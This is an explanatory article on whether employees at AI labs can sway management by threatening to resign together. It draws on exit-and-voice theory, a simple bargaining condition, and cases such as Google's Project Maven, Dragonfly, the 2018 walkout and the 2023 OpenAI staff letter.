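# Threats of collective resignation as a source of staff influence at AI labs

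## What it means for lab staff to have power through leaving

A threat of collective resignation is a statement by a group of employees that they will leave together unless their employer does, or stops doing, a particular thing. Such threats matter to the debate about AI risk because some people who worry about that risk have argued that careful researchers should take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argue that the labs cannot easily replace these researchers, so a lab that wants to keep them will have to listen to them. The best-known threat came in November 2023, after OpenAI's board decided to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI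 board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman soon returned to his job.

Almost none of the signatories had a formal say in who ran OpenAI. At a lab, as at most companies, managers decide what to build and release, a board appoints and dismisses the top managers, and investors supply the money. A researcher who thinks a new model is too dangerous to release has no vote on it. In *Researchers United?*, a Brookings commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist argues that technical staff hold more of the real power at AI labs than people assume, but concedes that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. The leaders control the budgets, which can reach hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars for one model, and when someone resigns in frustration, another person takes the job, often with similar ideas.

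One answer is to change who decides. The same venture capitalist suggests that staff could press for an elected representative on the board or for a works council, a formal body through which employees advise executives. Staff who have neither have to influence the people who decide. Inside influence is the claim that people worried about AI risk can change a lab's decisions in this way by working there.

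The threat of leaving could give lab staff power through persuasion or through the harm their departure would do to the lab. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, touched on both in a 2019 interview when he advised researchers to "vote with their feet" and added that they could achieve a lot through "soft influence". Belfield (2020) opens *Activism by the AI Community* with that remark and studies six years of campaigning by AI researchers through two frameworks that correspond to these channels. One treats researchers as a community of experts whom decision-makers consult because they know the subject. Such experts have the most influence when the issue is uncertain, they have access to the people in charge, and they agree among themselves. The other treats researchers as workers who bargain with an employer, where the outcome depends on how much each side would lose if they failed to agree.

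If managers still think the staff are wrong, persuasion has failed, but the managers may give way anyway to avoid losing people. Collective resignation influences managers in this second way. In practice, an observer often cannot tell which kind of influence worked, because managers who drop a project after a staff protest may have changed their minds or may have worried about how many people would leave.

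### Exit and voice

The usual terms come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation or ceasing to buy from it. Voice means staying and trying to change it through complaint, argument or protest. Hirschman's later summary, *Exit and voice* (2008), describes exit as powerful but blunt. Managers who see people leave learn that something is wrong but not what, and most of those who leave have no interest in fixing it. Voice conveys far more information, but it takes time and effort, may bring reprisals, and usually needs several people to act together.

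Hirschman argues that an important group's complaints carry more weight when managers know its members could leave, but tend to fade once they do. In his example of a declining public school, the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have pressed for reform. The same could happen at a lab whose most worried researchers resign one at a time over several years, each for good reasons. Every departure leaves fewer people inside to object to the next decision, so the option to leave gives staff the most influence before they use it.

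Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, turned this vocabulary into a simple game between a government and a citizen, which also applies fairly well to an employer and its staff. The government has taken something from the citizen. She can leave, put up with it, or protest at some loss to herself. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she must either leave or stay.

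The solution comes from working backwards from that last choice. An ignored citizen leaves only if she does better elsewhere than by staying on the new terms. A government that foresees her leaving will give way only if it values keeping her more than it values what it took. Both conditions have to hold, so a citizen gets nothing if she has nowhere better to go or if the government can do without her. Clark, Golder and Golder think Hirschman got one thing backwards. He wrote that people often decide whether to leave in the light of what voice could achieve, whereas in their game what voice can achieve depends on whether the person would leave.

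Two further results affect how to interpret the record of AI labs. If the citizen's outside option (the best thing she can do without an agreement) is good enough, she leaves without protesting, even when a protest would have worked. A researcher with a very generous offer from a rival may do the same, so her quiet departure is not evidence that the lab would have refused her. Silence among those who stay is equally hard to interpret, because a lab may depend heavily on its staff and still ignore them if they have nowhere better to go.

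### Petitions, strikes and resignations

Staff can press a lab in several ways, which differ in what the lab loses and when. People who sign a petition state a view and keep working, so the lab loses nothing immediately, although managers may take the number of signatures as a hint of how many people might eventually leave. In April 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project.

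Employees who join a walkout or a strike intend to return to their jobs. A walkout lasts a few hours or a day, and its main purpose is to show how many employees are taking part. A strike continues until the employer settles or the employees give up, so the employer's losses grow each day. The terms can overlap. Belfield describes the Google protest of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees and contractors took part, as both a walkout and a one-day strike.

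Pantsios and Polachek (2017) summarise the economist John Hicks's 1932 theory of strikes, in which each expected length of strike corresponds to the highest wage an employer would pay to avoid it. In the United States, the main statute protecting the right to organise and bargain collectively excludes supervisors, and Dau-Schmidt and Ellis (2010), in *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, note that the courts have also excluded managerial employees and many professionals. The statute would probably not cover some senior researchers at labs.

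In a small survey of British technology workers that Belfield cites, 16% of those working in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers as a whole. A lone resignation in protest is a weak form of pressure because the lab has already lost the person, and conceding will not undo that loss unless the person would return. Managers have a reason to concede only if they think others will follow.

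Some people who resign also explain why in public, which combines exit with voice from outside. Much of the force of such a resignation comes from third parties such as journalists, customers, legislators and possible recruits. It can harm a lab much more than the loss of one employee's work. But the person has to be free to talk, and Belfield points out that non-disclosure agreements often keep technology workers quiet even after they have left.

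A joint threat to resign differs from all of these because the loss is large, permanent and still avoidable. While still employed, the staff say what they want and that they will leave if they don't get it. In the OpenAI letter, as Fortune (2023) quoted it, the signatories demanded that every current board member resign, said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all OpenAI employees, and promised to leave "imminently" if the board refused. A group can also make its threat long before any dispute by naming a red line, an act by the lab that would make its members leave. A worried researcher might prefer this version because it could stop a decision before managers commit to it.

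### The concession condition

When should such a threat work? A lab has reason to give way when

**p × L(n) > D**

Here n is the number of people who threaten to leave. L(n) is what the lab would lose if they all left: delayed work, lost knowledge, hiring costs, and perhaps customers and investors. p is the managers' estimate of how likely the group is to leave if they refuse its demand. D is what the lab would lose by conceding. The left-hand side is the loss the managers should expect from refusing.

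Suppose a group of researchers makes a demand, and the lab would lose 100 units of value by meeting it and 500 if the group left. If the managers put the chance of departure at 0.1, they expect to lose 50 by refusing, which is less than 100, so they refuse. If they put it at 0.5, they expect to lose 250, so they accept. Only the managers' belief about the chance of departure differs between the two cases. The break-even chance is the loss from accepting divided by the loss from departure, D/L(n), which here is 0.2.

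A sincere threat can therefore fail. If the lab would lose only 80 from the departure, managers would do better to refuse even if they were certain that staff would leave, because they would lose more by conceding. A sincere threat also fails if it isn't credible, meaning that managers don't expect staff to carry it out if they refuse. Since p is the managers' belief, a bluff that they believe works as well as a real intention.

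The inequality is close to the result of Clark, Golder and Golder. In their game, D is the value of what the government took and L is the value to it of keeping the citizen. If she is certain to leave when ignored, the government gets D by ignoring her and L by giving way, so it gives way when L is greater than D. If she would leave only with probability p, ignoring her is worth D + (1 − p) × L, since she may stay anyway, and giving way is better when p × L is greater than D. Their game does not explain where n comes from, because it treats the citizen, or a whole group of citizens, as a single player.

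D includes more than the direct losses from meeting the demand. If a lab agreed to hold back a model for three months, it would forgo revenue and lose ground to rivals. Its managers would also have shown that threats work, and they may expect another one next year, over something bigger. This fear of inviting further demands can make D large even when the request is trivial, which is one reason managers might refuse a concession that looks small from outside. A narrow demand tied to a single red line probably raises the fear less than an open-ended one. If managers are persuaded that the delay is a good idea anyway, they will estimate D to be lower, so a weaker threat will be enough.

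L depends largely on how scarce and replaceable the researchers are, p on what they would gain and lose by leaving, and n on whether employees can count on one another. These overlap with the factors that Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list for unions' bargaining power, among them the supply of replacement workers and the employees' commitment to collective action. They describe bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while keeping one's own costs down. In *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach (2006) looks at the same situation from the leaders' side. Exit is costly, leaders can prevent it by choosing a different policy, and members with a voice in that policy get a share of what everyone saves by avoiding exit.

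Dau-Schmidt and Ellis call the economists' models of bargaining "mere caricatures" that nonetheless offer insight, and the same is true of the concession condition. It treats departure as all or nothing, though half the group might go. It treats the lab as one decision-maker, though a board, a chief executive and a large investor may each put different values on L and D. It ignores the damage that a refused threat can do to morale even if nobody leaves. L should also exclude people who would have left anyway, since a concession would not keep them. Hardly anyone outside a lab could put reliable numbers on these quantities. The condition is a simplification for comparing cases, and it shows whether one threat was stronger than another because the departures would do more damage, the threat was more believable, or the demand was smaller.

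### Safety staff and capabilities researchers

When n employees threaten to resign, it matters a great deal whether they are safety staff or capabilities researchers. Safety staff work to reduce the risks of a lab's models, and capabilities researchers work to make the models more capable. The line between the two groups is blurred, since training a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell.

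Safety staff are presumably the most likely to object on safety grounds, but they may also be the people whose departure hurts the lab least in the short run. Their departure might not delay the next model, and could even speed it up if they had been arguing for more tests and slower releases. For a manager who cares mainly about speed, L could be close to zero. But safety staff also reassure customers, regulators and recruits, and a lab that loses many of them at once may lose some of that confidence.

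If the departure of 30 safety staff would mean a loss of 60 for the lab, they cannwin a concession worth 100, however determined they are to leave. If enough capabilities researchers join them to raise the loss to 500, the lab breaks even on the concession when the chance of departure is one in five. But the colleagues who would add most to L may not share the safety staff's worry, and managers who know this will lower their estimate of p.

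## Petitions, walkouts and resignations at Google and other technology firms

Between 2018 and 2021, Google staff protested against a military contract, a censored search engine, the company's handling of sexual harassment, an appointment to an ethics council and the removal of a well-known researcher. Very few threatened to resign, and no group made a joint threat on the scale of the OpenAI letter. The cases still help in assessing the concession condition, because some demands would have required Google to give up much more than others.

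### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects in drone footage. Google began working on it in late 2017 without telling most of its staff. The first resistance came from a few engineers in the cloud division, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine". According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), they refused in early 2018 to build an "air gap", a security feature that keeps one customer's data on physically separate machines and that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts. One source said Urs Hölzle, the company's top technical executive, postponed the feature, while another said only that the engineers got its scope reduced. The feature was not very hard to build, so Google could easily have assigned it to others. The refusal seems to have mattered more as an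 example than as an obstacle, since current and former employees described it as the catalyst for the larger protests.

Journalists revealed the contract in March 2018. By April 4 more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest (Shane and Wakabayashi, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. By mid-May nearly 4,000 had signed, and about a dozen employees were resigning, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some objected to the use of AI in drone warfare. Others were leaving because they thought executives had stopped listening, and one could no longer in good faith recommend working at Google. The company showed little sign of changing its position at that point. Executives had defended Maven in staff meetings, and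 Google was a leading contender for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not seek another Maven contract when the current one expired in March 2019. By then, about three months after most employees first heard of the project, more than 4,000 people had signed the petition, which Bloomberg put at roughly 5% of full-time staff. A week later Google published its AI Principles, which ruled out work on weapons but allowed other sales to the military. In October it dropped its bid for the Pentagon's JEDI contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google did so because it was not sure the work would fit the principles and because it disliked the plan to give the whole contract to one supplier. Google also lacked security certifications that Amazon and Microsoft already held, so it may have given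 up a contract it was unlikely to win.

The staff got less than the announcement suggested. In early 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told employees in an email that another company would take over Maven and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, also quoted Walker as saying that Google was still exploring military work, such as cybersecurity and training. Google let one contract expire on schedule but never accepted the demand for a general policy against military work.

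### Project Dragonfly

Dragonfly was a search engine for China that would have hidden results on topics such as human rights and peaceful protest. The Intercept (2018) reported that only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees knew of it before reporters exposed it in August 2018. More than 1,400 employees, or about 1.6%, then signed a letter asking for an ombudsman, more openness and "a seat at the table".

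Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned that month. Colleagues had urged him to wait, since the company might still decide against a launch. He replied that his resignation might change the decision only if he left before it was made. He believed that about five people had resigned over Dragonfly, while BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Quitting Over The Company's Secretive China Search Project* described an internal list with seven names. Poulson was surprised that so few had resigned and found it "incredible how little solidarity there is on this".

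In late November, after a new open letter against Dragonfly had grown from 10 signatures to 649 within days, the engineer Liz Fong-Jones tried to organise something closer to a joint threat. She asked colleagues to pledge money to support anyone who went on strike or joined a mass resignation, and raised $100,000 in three hours, which she offered to match, according to The Register's *Google internal revolt grows as search-engine Spartacuses prepare strike over China* (2018). Her red line was Google launching Dragonfly without a proper privacy review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*. She was prepared to resign on February 1. Such a fund makes leaving easier to afford, so it should make staff more likely to leave. But managers could see that the staff disagreed. Several hundred employees had reportedly signed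 a memo in favour of Dragonfly, arguing that Google could hardly make information universally accessible while most of its services were unavailable in China.

A dispute over data damaged Dragonfly more directly. Engineers had been building the prototype with search queries from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned. Google's rules required its privacy staff to review such use, but nobody had told them. They found out from the press and confronted the executives in charge, and Google then barred the engineers from using the data, according to The Intercept's *Google's Secret China Project "Effectively Ended" After Internal Confrontation* (2018). One source called the data "integral to Dragonfly". By mid-December Google had moved several groups of engineers to other work.

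The privacy staff had a formal role in approving products, which most of the petitioners lacked, and they are not reported to have threatened to leave. But they were not solely responsible for the outcome. They learned what was happening only because someone had leaked it, and two sources thought that the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google had forced executives to shelve the plan. Members of Congress were also asking about it. According to TechSpot (2019), insiders reported in March 2019 that some 900 changes had been made to Dragonfly's code since December, which Google dismissed as inaccurate speculation. That July, a Google vice president told a Senate hearing that the company had terminated the project, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019).

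### The walkout of November 2018

On November 1, 2018, more than 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices around the world (Segarra, *More Than 20,000 Google Employees Participated in Walkout Over Sexual Harassment Policy*, 2018). They were responding to press reports that Google had shielded or paid off senior executives who had committed sexual misconduct. The turnout equaled about a fifth of Google's employees, but the share of employees who took part was lower because the count included contractors. The walkout probably put little economic pressure on the company because management had approved it (Meyer, *Google Employees Are Staging Walk-Outs Over Sexual Harassment Across the Globe*, 2018).

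The organisers' first demand was an end to forced arbitration, which requires employees to settle disputes with the company privately instead of in court. They also wanted published statistics on harassment, data on pay gaps and an employee representative on the board. Within a week Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, made arbitration optional for individual claims of sexual harassment and assault and promised staff more information about investigations, according to Fortune's *Google Ends Forced Arbitration After Employee Walkout* (2018). The organisers kept campaigning. In February 2019 Google made arbitration optional for all disputes with its employees, but did not require the outside firms that supply some of its workers to do the same, according to KTVU's *Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes* (2019).

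Google conceded much less on the other demands. A year later, the Los Angeles Times' *The Google walkout* (2019) compared each demand with the company's response and found that Google had agreed to an internal report on harassment instead of a public one, and had not answered the demands for pay data and a board seat. Arbitration was also fairly easy to give up, since Facebook, Uber and Microsoft had recently ended it for claims of sexual assault or harassment. A board seat would have given staff a say in every later dispute, which is presumably why managers wanted to avoid it.

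Four of the seven organisers had resigned by the following summer, and Wired reported that two of them accused Google of retaliation. Hirschman's worry about exit applies here, because Google had lost several of the people most able to organise the next protest.

### The ethics council and Timnit Gebru

The fastest success came in spring 2019. On March 26 Google announced a council of outside advisers on the ethics of AI. Employees objected to one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her comments about transgender people and immigration. Another member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew on March 30, and employees began circulating a petition against James on April 1, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed it,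 Common Dreams (2019) reported. On April 4 Google disbanded the whole council, saying in a statement quoted by Time that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

About 2.5% of Google's workforce signed the petition over its AI ethics council, half the share that had opposed Project Maven, and there is no report that any of them threatened to resign. Google still ended the council, which was nine days old and earned no money. Hardly any pressure was necessary because Google lost little by ending it except some embarrassment.

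Timnit Gebru, by contrast, left Google without getting the conditions she had set. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and in late 2020 she was in dispute with managers over a paper on the risks of large language models. She set conditions for taking her name off the paper and wrote that if Google did not meet them she would "work on a last date". Jeff Dean, the head of AI, treated this as a resignation. The Next Web (2020) reported Gebru's statement that Google had fired her over an email to colleagues. Information Age quoted her as saying that she had asked for conditions and had planned to respond after her holiday. According to Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, a vice president, Megan Kacholia, wrote that Google could not meet the conditions, accepted Gebru's resignation and wanted her to leave sooner than she had proposed.

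On either account, Gebru told managers that she would leave if they refused her conditions, and they took the opportunity to remove her. A threat to leave unless the company makes a concession depends on the company wanting to keep the person. If managers think they would be better off without a critic, her threat gives them an easy way to remove her. A larger group has some protection, because the company can't push everyone out without stopping its own work.

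More than 2,600 of Google's 135,000 employees, about 1.9%, signed a letter supporting Gebru. The Ethical AI team asked for apologies, for Kacholia's removal from its chain of command and for Gebru to be offered a more senior job, as Eidelson and Bergen reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (2020). By early February 2021 two people had resigned in protest, according to Gadgets 360 (2021): David Baker, a director who had spent 16 years at the company, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer. Kannan said that Google had crossed a personal red line he had written down when he started the job. Gebru did not return, and in February Google also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader.

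### Microsoft, Amazon and KAIST

Staff at other companies had less success. In June 2018, during the outcry over the separation of migrant families at the US border, Microsoft employees asked their company in a letter to end its work for the immigration enforcement agency, and Amazon employees wrote to ask theirs to stop selling facial recognition to police forces. Neither company agreed. In early 2019 Microsoft staff objected to an Army contract for augmented-reality headsets worth up to about $480 million, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly defended it within days.

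The signatories at Microsoft and Amazon, like most of those at Google, did not say they would leave. But Microsoft and Amazon had more to lose than Google by giving in. Both were established government suppliers and wanted the JEDI contract. If either had dropped one agency because its employees disapproved, other agencies might have doubted that they could rely on it.

The boycott of KAIST, a South Korean research institute, shows how a credible threat can work when the demand is easy to meet. One of KAIST's centres was collaborating with an arms company, Hanwha Systems, and researchers elsewhere feared that it would develop weapons that select and kill targets on their own. Belfield recounts that in April 2018, 50 of these researchers pledged to stop collaborating with any part of the institute. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons.

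The threat was credible because the signatories didn't work for KAIST and could carry it out without losing a salary. It applied to the whole institute, although the dispute was over the activities of one centre, so KAIST stood to lose much more than what was in dispute. KAIST also only had to make a statement, and if it had never planned to build autonomous weapons, it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

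### What moved the managers

| Case | Main demand | People taking part | Resignations | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven, 2018 | Cancel the contract; no military work | Over 4,000 (about 5%) | About a dozen | Contract not renewed; weapons work ruled out | About 3 months |
| Dragonfly, 2018–19 | Oversight, later cancellation | 1,400 (about 1.6%) | Five to seven | Work stalled, then ended | 4 months to stall, 11 to confirmation |
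| Walkout, 2018 | End forced arbitration; board seat | Over 20,000, with contractors (up to a fifth) | Some organisers, later | Arbitration optional; no board seat | 1 week, then under 4 months for all disputes |
| Ethics council, 2019 | Remove one member | Nearly 2,500 (about 2.5%) | None reported among staff | Council disbanded | 3 days from petition |
| Gebru, 2020–21 | Offer her a more senior job; apologise | Over 2,600 (about 1.9%) | Two by February 2021 | She did not return | None |
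| Microsoft and Amazon, 2018–19 | Drop government contracts | Small shares of staff | None threatened jointly | Refused | None |
| KAIST, 2018 | No autonomous weapons | 50 outside researchers | Boycott instead | Public assurance | Soon after |

How much Google stood to lose by conceding explains these outcomes better than the number of people taking part, which explains little. Google quickly gave up things it could easily do without, took months over Maven and Dragonfly, and never conceded a board seat for an employee. More than 20,000 people failed to win that seat, while fewer than 2,500 got the ethics council dissolved within days. However, it is easy to call a concession minor after a company has made it, and the comparison rests on a few famous cases.

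Maven offers the best view of managers' thinking because several of their internal messages leaked, many of them about publicity. Fortune (2018) reported that Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, worried in an email about what would happen if the media took up the theme of Google secretly building AI weapons. Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to an account that OSnews reproduced. She had also told them that the contract was worth only $9 million, when Google expected $15 million and possibly far more. She later wrote that she had not corrected the figure sooner because the correction would leak and start another "press cycle".

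The effects of publicity and staff pressure were hard to separate, however, because the protest was much of the story that reporters covered, and employees supplied many of the documents. *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that the company hoped to head off a rebellion by its staff. Managers may also have feared that the publicity would deter researchers they wanted to hire.

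A dozen resignations meant little to a company with more than 80,000 employees, but managers had to consider who might follow. Suppose they expected 1% of the 4,000 signatories to leave over Maven, at a replacement cost of $300,000 each. The expected loss would be 40 × $300,000, or $12 million, close to the revenue Google initially expected from the contract. These figures are illustrative, and nothing in the leaked messages suggests that anyone at Google made such an estimate, but they show that even a low chance of departure could outweigh a contract of this size. However, executives also thought Maven could grow to $250 million a year. More than 800 people would have had to leave to match that, and there was no sign that so many would.

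Google may have thought that it could drop Maven and still win other military business, since it kept pursuing JEDI for four more months and its principles left room for defence customers. If so, D was close to the value of that one small contract, and the harm from either bad press or a modest number of departures could have exceeded it.

Some senior people also had doubts. Executives at DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, said they completely opposed military and surveillance work, according to New York Times reporting quoted in The Loop's *Google, the Pentagon, and weaponized AI* (2018). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who had taken the company's search engine out of China in 2010, said he first heard of Dragonfly when it became public. The protests may therefore have strengthened one side of an existing argument among executives.

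The only explicit group threat to resign in the reporting dates from 2013. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance, several engineers confronted Hölzle over claims that Google had helped the government, and they said they would leave. A former executive who was present told Bloomberg that Hölzle voiced his support for them. The episode is weak evidence about bargaining power, because he apparently agreed with the engineers. Belfield puts more weight on the scarcity of AI researchers. The cases are consistent with that view, but also with the simpler explanation that Google gave up little to avoid bad press.

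### How the companies adapted

Google began to make organising harder while the protests were still going on. In 2018 it cut off employees' access to documents about Dragonfly and stopped remote staff from watching company-wide meetings on their own computers. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, later told the journalist Beatrice Nolan, in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026), that Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Employees could use channels like these to find out how many colleagues agreed with them.

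Companies also became more willing to punish employees who protested. In 2018 Google approved a walkout by 20,000 employees. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people almost immediately and about 50 in all, by the organisers' count. Unlike those who walked out in 2018, the 2024 protesters occupied offices, but anyone considering a protest now had a reason to expect dismissal.

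Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched US newspapers for reports of actions by employees of Google and Microsoft. The search, run in March 2025, returned 11,859 articles, which two readers narrowed to 154 relevant ones describing 153 separate actions. Anonymous leaks and whistleblowing made up 22% of the actions, mild internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. Resignations and public protests became visible only after 2015. The number of reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell, which could mean that employees protested less or that newspapers covered them less. The counts do not measure how often protests succeeded.

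Abdalla argues from particular cases that worker protests now succeed less often, partly because companies retaliate more. Some companies have also signed contracts that bar them from cancelling because of pressure from workers. A company bound by such a clause would have to break the contract to satisfy its staff, so D rises before any protest begins. Its managers can also truthfully tell employees that the decision is no longer management's to make.

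The job market has also become worse for staff. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that technology companies have laid off close to 400,000 people since the start of 2025. Emily Mazo, who studies labour organising at Columbia University, told Bansal that technology workers feel much more precarious than they did five or ten years ago. Engineers with fewer jobs to go to are less likely to resign in protest, and their employers know this. AI researchers are still in much greater demand than most engineers, but most of the people who signed the letters of 2018 were not AI researchers.

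In February 2025 Google removed the pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Staff had won the pledge as a company policy, so managers could change it once they no longer feared the reaction. Military work was also worth far more by then. Maven began as a contract of $9 million to $15 million, while the US defence budget for 2026 set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomous systems, according to The Next Web.

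In spring 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a protest letter that eventually drew about 1,000 signatures. The agreement states that the technology is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the government. One of them, Charlie Bullock, said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military.

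Refusing had also become riskier. When Anthropic rejected similar terms earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Google's managers could therefore expect to lose more than the contract if they conceded to their staff. Their staff were also less informed than in 2018. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Google had never clearly announced the agreement internally, and that some colleagues did not know there was a letter to sign.

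## The case for staff influence as argued before 2023

In May 2019, six months after the Google walkout, Demis Hassabis advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet", meaning that they should avoid companies whose results they disagreed with. ZDNet reported the remark in its coverage of his talk in Princeton, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study (2019). Hassabis reasoned that researchers were scarce and companies needed to attract them, so "researchers individually have a lot of power".

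Hassabis was describing a choice between employers, in which researchers avoid or leave a careless lab. The case for influence from inside a lab also assumes that managers will change course to keep their current staff. Hassabis ran a lab that was competing for the same researchers, so his advice benefited him as long as they thought well of DeepMind.

Researchers still move often. In June 2026 Semafor quoted Hassabis calling the job market "ferociously competitive". Several senior people left DeepMind that August. Current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that so many were leaving because of cash-heavy offers from rivals, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. The reasons they gave did not include safety. Even when researchers are scarce and mobile, they may use their freedom mainly to get a better job.

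Between 2019 and 2022 other people built a longer argument on the same facts. They argued that good AI researchers are scarce, so labs compete for them, and that enough of these researchers share values that they will act together when a lab does something they think is wrong. Researchers can therefore make labs more careful, the argument went, and people who worry about AI should join labs to add to their number. Hardly anyone set out the whole argument in one place. Hassabis made the points about scarcity and competition. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gave the fullest account of shared values and bargaining power. Most of the advice to join came from career guides and forum posts, which usually gave other reasons for it.

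### Belfield's account of bargaining power

Belfield attributed the successes of AI activism up to 2019 to a coherent shared culture and high demand for scarce talent. The culture matters most in his first framework, which treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a group of experts with shared beliefs and policy aims. The experts who influenced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences are a standard example. Such a community is more effective if it can cite respected data and gets involved before the terms of a debate are fixed. Belfield thought conditions were broadly favourable in 2020 but expected the opportunity to shrink as AI became less novel and more political.

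For bargaining power he took five factors from Dau-Schmidt and Ellis and gave a verdict on each:

- The companies' products help staff. Online services need constant maintenance, so managers can't easily sit out a dispute, and firms that sell to the public have to worry about their reputation. Google is more exposed in this way than Palantir, which relies more on large clients.
- The structure of bargaining favours employers, because few technology workers belong to unions and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. Many could find similar pay elsewhere, which helps a little. Financial or legal support from outside groups might help too, and new union laws could help more.
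- The way labs work helps staff. Labs depend on highly skilled people who are hard to replace, and can't keep going with a skeleton crew. Staff would lose some of this advantage if labs moved from research to applying known methods, which takes less skill.
- The job market helped staff in 2020. Specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, which Belfield took as evidence that demand exceeded supply. He expected the supply to grow and did not know whether demand would keep up.
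- Commitment to collective action seemed fairly high, since several well-known employees had already resigned over matters of principle.

Belfield's main evidence for the last of these is the British survey of resignations over harmful products, which the think tank Doteveryone published in 2019. He calls the survey small-scale, and only some of the respondents were AI workers, so a handful of people could have changed the 16% figure for that group a lot. The figure counts people who left, perhaps one at a time and without asking for anything, so it is better evidence that AI workers will give up a job than that they will act together.

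The five factors cover what a dispute would do to each side, but they omit what the company would lose by agreeing. That loss explained the Google cases better than the number of protesters did. The framework therefore does little to explain why staff at Microsoft and Amazon did so much worse than staff at Google.

In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as veto players, a term from political science for actors who must all agree before the status quo can change. On military AI he counts three: the government, the managers of AI organisations and their employees. Few leading American AI organisations were working on autonomous weapons at the time. The government and some managers wanted more collaboration, and many employees did not. Veto players block change more easily when there are more of them, their positions are far apart, and each is internally united. Belfield finds that the players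 were few but disagreed widely, and that the employees were fairly united. He suspects that managers and officials had thought they were the only two players and had not prepared for a third.

No rule gives employees this veto, so they have it only if so many refuse to work on a project that the company can't staff it. A company that needs, say, 50 engineers out of several thousand may find them easily. Google's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon went ahead despite a letter from about 1,000 employees. A veto also can only block changes. It could help staff who want to keep a lab out of weapons work. But at a lab whose normal business is to train ever more capable models, staff who want a slower pace are asking for a change, and managers can block it.

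Belfield left open whether the supply of talent would catch up with demand and whether the AI community would stay cohesive. A doctorate in machine learning takes about four years in Britain and six in the United States, so new funding for training takes years to affect the job market. Newcomers might have less in common, since they would not all have spent years at the same small conferences, although university courses in AI ethics might make them more willing to act. He listed internal mailing lists and chat rooms among the tools that held the community together, and Google later closed many of its lists. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still cites his two conditions, shared culture and scarce talent, to explain why activism had worked.

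### How far researchers shared values

The best evidence on cohesion from this period is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021), a survey of researchers publishing at the two leading machine-learning conferences. More than half (58%) strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. If their own organisation decided to do such work, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out publicly. The researchers agreed much less about military work in general. On average, they very weakly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and weakly supported work on military logistics.

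It is easy to say in a survey that one would resign, and the question combined resigning with threatening to resign. About a dozen Google employees resigned over Maven, out of more than 4,000 who signed the petition. The comparison is a little unfair because Maven's software labeled drone footage, which is some way from a weapon that selects its own targets, but the gap between the survey answers and actual resignations is very large. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work in universities.

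Sixty-eight percent of respondents wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47% in a 2016 survey that defined safety differently. Zhang and colleagues asked about resignation only in connection with military work, so their results don't show how many would have resigned over an unsafe model. The share was probably much smaller than 68%, because people can want more safety research without thinking that their own employer has done anything wrong.

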